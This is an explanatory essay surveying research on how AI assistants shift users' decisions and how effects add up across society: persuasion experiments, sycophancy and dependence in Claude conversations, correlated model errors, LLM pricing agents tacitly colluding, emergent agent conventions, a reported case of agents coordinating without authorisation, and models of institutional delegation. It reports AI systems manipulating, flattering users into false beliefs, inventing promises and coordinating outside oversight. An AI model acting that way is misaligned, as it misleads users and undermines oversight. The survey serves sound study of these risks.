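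The researchers had given the model a hidden goal to move each person towards one side. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For others, they didn't ask for those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third had no AI and read a set of cards that leaned towards one side. The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and crossed over.

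| | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, where 1 means the AI had the same effect as the cards. For the AI told to manipulate, the ratios are 2.1 for policy, 3.4 for investments and 1.4 for health. For the AI given only the goal, they are 1.8, 3.1 and 0.8, though the health result could be due to chance.

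Actions changed less than opinions. About 34% of the people who read cards about a policy agreed to sign a matching petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two versions of the AI. The effect on donations to a campaign group was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the investment study, 52% of the card readers staked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of the people in the two AI groups. The AI had no clear effect on whether people paid for a supplement.

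The comparison with slanted cards measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so the AI's whole effect compared with balanced information could be larger. The set-up may also explain the weak results for health. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually convincing, while participants found the AI repetitive and not very helpful on that subject. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, which is a reason not to assume that any of these percentages would hold everywhere.

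A separate AI model checked the policy conversations and found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about policy at nearly the same rate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while blaming some other group was associated with more. An auditor who judged the nurse's assistant by counting its appeals to guilt could therefore approve it even if it was changing many people's minds.

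The hidden goal seems to matter more than the instruction to manipulate. In simulated conversations, the tactics appeared in 22.3% of the model's responses when it had only the hidden goal, and in 1.9% when it had to help a person reach a decision with no side to favour. Companies and parties can supply hidden goals. A bus operator, for example, could offer the nurse a free "consultation helper" that has one. In these cases someone has chosen which side the assistant favours, so researchers have to look at ordinary use to learn whether assistants change decisions when nobody has given them a side.

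### What people ask for in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this so far, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Its lead author works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of its other authors co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under their definition, a person in a particular situation is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of those directions. The definition doesn't measure how much power she has, so a prisoner can be more empowered in this sense than a millionaire. It also doesn't count every loss of a skill or every act of deference as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate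 by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off, and a patient who trusts a good doctor may be acting exactly as she wishes.

Researchers can't determine a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make such harm possible. A small AI model first discarded conversations unlikely to involve disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for four circumstances that might make harm more likely: a vulnerable user, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so researchers didn't have to read anyone's chats.

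According to Anthropic's own summary and its chart of the results, the rates were roughly these.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are alarming but rare. Some users suspected that relatives or spies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right. Others asked its permission for everyday choices and called it "Master". Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The milder cases are closer to the nurse's, and the most common problem among them involved users' actions. At the moderate level, a user regularly hands over significant individual decisions, often by asking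 what to do or say. She may be happy with the outcome, since a moderate rating means only that the assistant could have substituted its judgement for hers.

The rate varied greatly with the subject of the conversation. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the rate was well below 1%. In Anthropic's chart, the rate for legal and government matters is about 3%. The risk is therefore highest where there is no agreed test of a good answer. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a user who is told that their husband is manipulative has no comparable way to check.

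Users mostly invited this. They asked "am I wrong?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer without arguing. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, where the AI pushed people towards a view, these users sought one from the AI. The most common way the AI affected beliefs was sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Outright invention was much rarer. The typical pattern was a spiral in which a user looked for confirmation, received it and then made a larger claim based on it.

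Such records can't show that agreement caused the user's later behaviour, because someone who is already angry may attract more agreement. Experiments can test whether it did. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose work Sharma and colleagues cite, studied people's real conflicts with others and found that a sycophantic AI made them less willing to repair the relationship. The nurse comes close to asking the assistant to agree that the ministry has wronged her. Such agreement might also make her less likely to propose a later bus, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test replies to a ministry.

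A few conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of cases, and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. The second group typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. The summaries included the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed distortion of values in this sample. They regard the figures as a lower bound, since people can regret something without going back to tell the assistant.

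These rates are estimates from an imperfect classifier. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a classifier could meet that standard while rating every severe case as moderate. The study covers only one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so a user who slowly came to depend on Claude over a year would appear as a series of unrelated chats. Its biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. A sister or colleague might also have told the user that her husband was manipulative, perhaps with less thought, and the data can't show what the user would have decided after talking to them instead.

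The evidence on change over time is suggestive at best. Because the company keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about mistakes, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

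### How approval could strengthen a tendency nobody wants

Suppose the company behind the nurse's assistant compares two versions of it. When a user is angry about a decision, one version tells her she has every right to be, while the other asks what she would accept instead. The first gets slightly more approval, so the company releases it. The people who chose it did not intend to make public consultations angrier. If the company repeats such comparisons every few months, its assistant could become steadily more agreeable without anyone deciding that it should.

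This process depends on several steps, and researchers have tested some of them. The first is that users approve of answers that could disempower them. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for beliefs, values and actions. This is only a correlation, since users rated whole conversations and we don't know what they would have thought of a different answer.

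Approval then has to affect how later models are trained, and there is a well-established method for this. Developers collect people's judgements of different answers, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as a reward when they train the assistant. They now also use written principles and artificial examples, but human feedback still plays a central part. Sharma and colleagues warn of what could happen if ratings like the ones they studied were used in training, but they don't show that those ratings were used to train any model.

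The next step in the argument is that the preference model rewards this tendency, but the one direct test was fairly reassuring. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited an assistant to take over a user's judgement, for example by asking it to decide for her. They generated 32 answers to each and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best from larger and larger batches. If the model had favoured taking over, its picks would have done so more often as the batches grew, but the rate hardly changed in either direction. On this evidence, training against that preference model would neither cause the problem nor cure it. The AI grader that classified the answers was inconsistent, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be even smaller than they measured. However, Anthropic had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well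 as helpfulness, and a company that cared only about ratings might get a different result.

Finally, the tendency has to grow from one generation of models to the next. The rising trend in rated conversations fits that prediction, but Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across its model generations. Developers who look for a fault can evidently train against it, even when users like it. So the complete loop is still an inference, and researchers looked for one of its links without finding it.

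Customers' choices between products could also complete the loop. A company that never trains on ratings might still lose customers to a rival whose assistant is more flattering. This is plausible because people tend to return to advisers who agree with them, but none of these studies measured whether users switch assistants for that reason.

Regret should work against the loop. Ratings fell below average when a conversation showed that a user had acted against her own values or judgement, so a developer who paid attention to ratings would notice a problem. But most people rate an answer before they have lived with its consequences. Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it also kept giving above-average ratings, presumably because they still believed it. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would therefore not learn of mistakes its customers never discover.

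### Good advice, influence and control

If the nurse had misread the plan and the bus would actually stop at the hospital door, she would reverse her reply when an assistant pointed this out, and she would be grateful. So a changed decision is not evidence of harm.

Akbulut and colleagues judge influence by how it works. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias, and they consider it wrong even if it fails or happens to do the person good. Sharma and colleagues judge influence by its result, which is whether the person's beliefs are true and their actions fit their values. An assistant that frightened the nurse into the reply she would have written anyway fails only Akbulut's standard, while an honest mistake about the timetable fails only Sharma's.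 It seems right to object in both cases. A change is objectionable if it rests on a falsehood, bypasses the user's judgement, or replaces the user's values with someone else's. One practical test is whether the nurse would stand by her reply after learning how the assistant had helped her reach it.

Persuasion by quantity is a hard case. An assistant that gives the nurse 37 relevant claims isn't tricking her, and all of them might be true. But she can't examine 37 claims before her shift, so she isn't really weighing reasons, and her opinion may change because there are so many. Changes to her values are also hard to judge. If an assistant mentions that some older passengers can't climb the steps of a bus, the nurse might care about them from then on. Most of us would call that learning, and people have always formed their values partly by listening to others. It would be different if the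 assistant had told her which passengers ought to matter most.

There is some evidence that assistants can improve people's judgement, but less than there is that they can change it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs. In their own experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. They suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, particularly since much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, but they didn't test whether participants made better decisions afterwards. The evidence of benefit is weaker for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI.

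The first of the five steps in the argument requires only that people decide differently because of their assistants, whether the influence is good or bad. The experiments show that AI systems can change people's decisions when someone has made the systems favor one side. For assistants that haven't been made to favor a side, the evidence comes mainly from research on flattery and records of people asking Claude to decide for them, and the size of the effect is unknown.

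An assistant can strongly influence its users without taking control from them. The nurse keeps control as long as she could reject the draft, ask a colleague or write the reply herself. She would lose it if she let the assistant answer every consultation in her name and no longer had a practical way to check or stop it, even if the assistant had no influence on her views and each reply said exactly what she would have said. Some users seem close to losing control in a more personal way. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the assistant, with remarks such as "I can't get through my day without you".

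Control also depends on being able to find out that something has gone wrong. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place in his town to meet an agent. After nobody came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation. The chatbot misled him far more badly than a slanted summary could mislead the nurse, but he found out when the agent didn't appear. The nurse will probably never have a reason to check what her assistant left out.

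## How influence on separate users adds up

A ministry deciding whether to replace a late train sees how many people oppose the change and how strongly, but not a nurse's conversation about it with her AI assistant. How far assistants can shift total opposition depends on how closely their influence on different users is correlated, and even a small correlation can be enough to make a difference.

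### Why a weak common push outweighs strong private ones

Suppose a million people rate the ministry's plan from 0 to 100, and each person's assistant shifts the rating, up for some and down for others. Two quantities determine how far the average moves. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely the individual shifts spread, and here it is 10 points. The correlation, r, measures how closely any two users' shifts go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. For N users, the standard deviation of the average shift is

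s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

The formula follows from splitting each shift into a part that all users share and a part private to each user. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the private part accounts for the rest. Averaging over N users divides the private variance by N, because the private parts mostly cancel, but leaves the shared variance unchanged.

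If the correlation r between users' shifts is 0, the average of a million shifts has a standard deviation of 0.01 points, which no ministry would notice. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1 point, 100 times as large, and adding more users hardly reduces it. The average for a million users then varies as much as the average for 100 users whose shifts are unrelated. Users couldn't detect the common push from their own experience, because its standard deviation is 1 point and that of the private part is nearly 10.

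In this example the common push changes direction between questions, favouring the bus in one consultation and the train in another. An assistant could also have a steady lean, which favours the same side every time. Averaging does not remove a steady lean, whatever the value of r.

Suppose 30% of voters in an election consult AI assistants that raise those voters' support for one party by 2 percentage points. The party's share of the whole vote then rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. In a two-party race the other side loses the same amount, so the margin changes by 1.2 points. That would turn a defeat by 49.5% to 50.5% into a victory by 50.1% to 49.9%, but it would not change the winner of most elections. The persuasion experiments produced much larger shifts than the 2 points assumed here, but these were mostly short-lived and came from AI systems told to take a side. The 0.6-point gain also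 depends on all the assistants favouring the same party. If half of those voters used assistants that favoured the other party equally strongly, the party's overall share would not change.

### How many sources there are

A few companies supply most assistants. According to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users across 25 markets in May 2026. Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude 245 million. Their shares of the global market were 46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%, and no other assistant had more than 3.3%. ChatGPT's share had been 65.3% in December 2024, so the market has become less concentrated.

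These shares show how much protection competition gives. If each person used only one assistant, the chance that two random users had the same one would have been at least 46% in December 2024 and about 31% in May 2026. Suppose that each assistant gives its own users a common push with an r of 0.01, and that rival assistants' pushes are unrelated. With the May 2026 shares, r across the whole population falls to about 0.003, and the typical swing in the average rating falls from 1 point to about 0.55. That is an improvement, but cutting the swing to 0.1 points would take a hundred assistants of equal size.

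Using several assistants could dilute the push further. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. But counting users may understate the concentration. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate of activity across six chatbots in September 2026, by which ChatGPT still dominates. If influence depends on how often people consult an assistant, share of sessions is the more relevant measure. Users also don't always choose an assistant deliberately. In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, a Sensor Tower executive attributes part of Gemini's growth to its place in Android, which runs on most Gemini users' phones.

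### Rival models make similar mistakes

Rival assistants fully protect a population only if their errors and preferences are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' errors are related. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, because agreement on right answers might only mean that both models were competent.

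Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 13%. On another set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that the leading assistants may be growing more alike in the mistakes they still make.

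These rates are not values of r, so they can't be used in the formula. They are also partly explained by how exams are written. Examiners make wrong answers tempting, so a class of students might fall for the same one too. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as its difference from human ratings. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates what the models have in common, because a mistake in a human rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

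A simulated job market showed the practical effect. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. A good recruiter would presumably also have rejected some of those applicants, but an applicant whom the models misjudged could not count on the next firm to judge her differently.

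The same problem affects anyone who asks a second assistant to check the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the correct answer often lost the vote.

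### Does the similarity reach people?

The evidence that models make their users more alike is strongest for writing. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without a language model. Those who used the model drew on a narrower range of words and ideas, and their essays were more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites similar results for stories and brainstorming. Access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more like one another, and people who brainstormed with a model came up with more similar ideas, though each felt more productive. These users have no reason to complain, because only someone who compares many people's work can see the lost variety.

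Switching to a rival product may not restore the variety. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which draws on several earlier studies, writing converges in style even when people use models from different companies. But similar style need not mean similar opinions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. If that held for the ministry's consultation, officials would read thousands of replies in the same polished style but still learn what people thought about the bus.

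Influence is hard to measure in written text because people can paste in a model's words without adopting them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech instead in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their study, since extended to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they used other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT.

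The best-known of these words is "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing it was about 44% above the comparison. The share was about 30% above in education and business, and slightly below in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but the change was statistically credible for only 15.

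An experiment with 496 people tested whether a short conversation could cause such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

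Like the podcast study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words associated with AI had become more common in unscripted speech, but the rise was moderate and much weaker than in writing. The models may have amplified words that were already spreading. A borrowed word such as "delve" matters little for human control, but it is useful as evidence because researchers can trace it. They have no comparable way to trace an option that millions of assistants leave off a list.

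### What weakens a common push

The use of "delve" on podcasts fell after mid-2024, and in business episodes it ended up 30% below the comparison. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's later models also used it less, which may explain part of the drop. Other words typical of AI writing, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than before, perhaps because fewer people knew them as signs of AI.

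Users can reverse an effect by deliberately avoiding what their assistants recommend, but ignoring the advice only shrinks it. If a random half of users ignore their assistants, the swing in the average rating and the 0.6-point change in the election both halve.

Personalisation could do more to preserve variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and assistants that adapt to one another. In the model, whether writers converge on one norm or keep separate ones depends on whether the developer gives them a shared assistant or one each, and whether their writing changes how it behaves. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) casts doubt on attempts to make models' output more varied, because the original training data still pull it towards dominant styles. Even a well-personalised assistant may vary only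 its style. It could be formal with the official and chatty with the nurse while giving both the same list of options.

Over-agreement is more complicated because the effects of the same habit, repeated across a billion conversations, can cancel out on one question and add up on another. An assistant that tells users they are right pushes each of them further in the direction they already favoured. If users are evenly divided, their average view stays the same but they move further apart. If most of the people who reply to a consultation are angry, the replies as a whole become angrier.

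The election arithmetic leaves out conversations between people. *The Homogenizing Effect* argues that AI-written text can influence readers who never use an assistant, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to. But the effect does not always grow in proportion to the amount of AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes experiments that varied the proportion of AI agents in groups playing a description game. The groups did not change steadily as that proportion rose.

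There is good evidence that models share errors and that their users' writing converges, but no one has measured r for decisions. The formula shows that r would not have to be large, but no one has established that it is above zero for the most important choices, such as how people vote or which trains a ministry buys.

### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Separate decisions can move together because they have a common source or because AI systems react to one another. Researchers have studied these reactions most closely in pricing.

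In one example market, four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 to make. Normal competition leads to a price of about 1.33 and a profit of 0.08 per firm in each round. If all four charged 2.05, as a monopolist would, each would earn 0.20. But a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08. High prices therefore tend to collapse unless firms expect their rivals to retaliate against a price cut.

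Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price. Other researchers have since argued that some of these results arise because the programs stop experimenting too soon. Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that in German local markets with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

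Q-learning was an unlikely threat in practice because it needs a long and costly training period, but language models don't need one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents control of prices in a two-firm version of the market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 rounds and its own notes. The instructions didn't suggest cooperation, and the agents weren't told that their competitor was a computer. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers later found the same pattern with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

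Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more charged less, though still above the competitive level. The first group also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs to a chosen round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then charged substantially more.

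Real competitors may use different software, which can lower prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents that mostly used the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to focus on long-run profit and "short-sighted" agents to focus on the present.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
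|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm reduced the high prices, as did adding a fifth seller. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

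Buying from different AI companies is a less reliable protection. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put cheap models from four companies into the four-firm market. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Firms using a small GPT model captured none, because their prices drifted above the level that would be most profitable for a monopolist. Markets with a mix of models were on average no more competitive than markets where every firm used the same model. Only the market with one firm on each model had significantly less collusion than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to set the high price, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and took more of the profit. So a regulator who penalised whichever firm raised prices first could miss the firms that gained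 most.

How pricing agents are deployed also affects the prices they set. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round and could see their rivals' past prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their strategy only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, and the agents in these experiments made none.

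Harm can come from shopping platforms as well as sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The customers lost out even though they had assistants of their own.

All these experiments used artificial markets with a few sellers and a clear measure of success. They show that AI systems can reach a joint outcome that no person designed, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that such outcomes are often easy to disrupt. Most collective decisions are less clearly structured. For example, AI assistants working for two different ministries have no shared profit to protect and nothing like a price to watch each round.

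### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can also settle on a common practice when there is no conflict between them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two random agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a group. The groups still converged on a single letter, and three of the four models did so by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

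Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. The preference emerged as the agents played. They usually kept a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had failed, but when their memories contained both successes and failures, they favored some letters over others. By an agent's third encounter, one letter already had an advantage, and each success strengthened it. A developer who tested agents one at a time could therefore find no bias and still release a population that develops one.

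Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they read about this well-known game in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers answer that recognising the game would not tell an agent which letter to choose, because that depends on which other agents it has met. The reply is persuasive about the choice of letter, but the models' general tendency to converge could still come from training.

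The spread of norms and conventions has other limits. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents with only a memory consistently failed to learn the unfamiliar norms they needed to join a group. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of AI systems developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs did not. This eases the worry that people will absorb the conventions of machines, but the suppliers' bidding assistants and the ministry's sorting assistant could still develop conventions that the official can't follow.

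### From similar behaviour to a joint plan

These cases differ in how closely the systems' actions are connected.

| | What connects the systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | A common source | Two models choose the same wrong answer. |
| Convention | Each adapts to the others it meets | Agents settle on one letter. |
| Tacit cooperation | Each expects the others to react, and acts accordingly | Pricing agents avoid a price war. |
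| Coordination on a task | They communicate and combine their work | Two train makers' bidding agents agree which will bid low. |
| Joint plan for control | They share an aim of gaining control and act on it | The same agents agree to make the ministry unable to manage without them. |

The AI testing organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated with one another without authorisation. This puts them at least as far along the scale as coordination on a task.

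Whether "no plan" is accurate depends on which outcome the plan is supposed to be about. If the outcome is the price in one market, "no plan" is already doubtful for tacit cooperation, because an agent that keeps its price up to prevent a price war has some idea of the market it wants. Fish and colleagues showed that changing the written notes that express this idea changes the price. Lee is more cautious about such notes, since a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its decision.

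If the outcome in question is who makes society's decisions, it can still be true that there was no plan even after AI systems begin to coordinate. Bidding agents that agree to fix the price of a train have a plan about trains. They would have a plan for the loss of human control only if they, or somebody directing them, also intended that loss and acted to bring it about. The claim that the systems did not coordinate at all becomes false as soon as the bidding agents make their deal.

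It can be hard to tell how far along the scale a group of AI systems is. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents may all contribute generously to a common fund because they imitate one another, because they share expectations about what is proper, or because each hopes for favourable treatment in return. Their contributions could look identical in each case, so researchers would have to change what the agents expect and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Fish and colleagues did with the notes.

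Someone can also deliberately steer a pattern that arose without a plan. Ashery and colleagues let groups of AI agents settle on a letter as their convention, then added agents that always used a different one. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on the model and on how strong the existing convention was. A company or government that wanted to steer a population of AI agents might therefore need to control only some of them. The rest would follow for the same reason as before, to match whomever they met next.

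## Why institutions hand decisions to AI and come to need people less

AI agents can keep a price high or settle on a convention only after somebody has let them make the decision. Ministries, train makers and banks can have good reasons to hand over decisions even if nobody wants people to have less say. An institution may delegate because its rivals would otherwise get ahead, or because its partners are easier to work with once both sides have delegated.

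### Delegating to keep up with rivals

Suppose 100 institutions each choose whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. An institution that delegates gains 3, in money or anything else it values. Its choice also causes a loss of 5, which all 100 institutions share equally. Part of that loss may be business it takes from the others. The rest may be damage to something they all use, such as the supply of people who can do the work without AI, which shrinks as fewer employers train them.

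Each institution loses only 5/100 = 0.05 from its own choice to delegate, so it gains 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 overall, whatever the other 99 do. All 100 therefore delegate, and each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. They would all have been better off if nobody had delegated, but an institution that stopped alone would fall from −2 to −4.95.

Delegation looks like a success at first. When 20 institutions have delegated, each is 2 ahead of where it started, while each of the other 80 is 1 behind. Delegators stay ahead until the sixtieth institution joins, so for more than half of the process they can honestly recommend delegation to everyone else.

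The bad outcome depends on the assumption that delegating harms the group more than it benefits the delegator. If the harm were 2 instead of 5, everybody would still delegate, and each would end up 1 better off. We can't tell from institutions' eagerness to delegate which case they are in, and nobody has measured the actual harm.

A liability of more than 2.95 for each delegator would stop institutions from delegating. At 3, an institution would lose 0.05 by delegating, so none would delegate and all would stay at zero without paying anything. A liability that is slightly too low can be worse than none. At 2.90, all 100 would still delegate, and if the money left the group, each would end up at −4.90. Courts would also have to identify the delegators. If they caught only half, the liability would have to exceed 5.90.

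Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect each institution to gain a lot from delegating to AI. A company can copy an AI system that does a job well instead of training each new employee. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes make people more expensive to employ, and few similar rules or taxes apply to AI systems. Workers and employers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which makes AI harder to do without. States compete for military and economic power, even though their ministries don't compete for customers, and rulers may prefer software to officials who can take bribes or build rival power bases.

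### Delegating to work with partners

Delegation can also spread without competition. A government ministry has no rivals, but the companies it deals with can make delegation more useful to it. A train maker might offer faster repairs to ministries whose software can report faults directly to the company's systems. A contract might require an answer within a minute, which no official could give. A supplier might stop offering the version of its product that works without AI.

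Suppose the benefit of delegating is 4 times the share of institutions that have already done so, and the cost is 1. Delegating then pays when

4 × share > 1, which means share > 25%

If 20% of institutions have delegated decisions to AI, the benefit is only 0.8, so they give it up one after another until nobody delegates. If 30% have, the benefit is 1.2, so others join until everybody delegates and each is 4 − 1 = 3 better off. A small push near 25% can therefore determine whether everybody or nobody delegates. The push could come from a large buyer that requires its suppliers to use AI, or from rivalry elsewhere in the economy.

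Everybody is happy with this result if the numbers include everything that matters. But adoption is hard to reverse, because an institution that left alone would lose its benefit of 3, and the others would follow only if more than 75% left together. If each delegation also does the group 5 units of harm, as in the game between rivals, full adoption leaves every institution at 3 − 5 = −2 again. An early charge of 1 on delegation would raise the tipping point to about 50% and might stop delegation from spreading. Once everybody had delegated, only a charge of more than 2.95 would make anyone stop.

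Kulveit and colleagues compare the pressure on individuals to adopt AI with the need for a lawyer in the legal system. Nobody has to hire one, but the other side has one and the procedures are designed for people who do. If most people and offices communicated through AI, someone who refused to use it could find ordinary life similarly difficult.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines a "production web", an economy of automated companies that forms through both competition and trade. Competition pushes companies to adopt management software, and trade then links the most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities. Manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them. One company in the web develops software that improves the management software, and within a few years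 most of the companies have replaced all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

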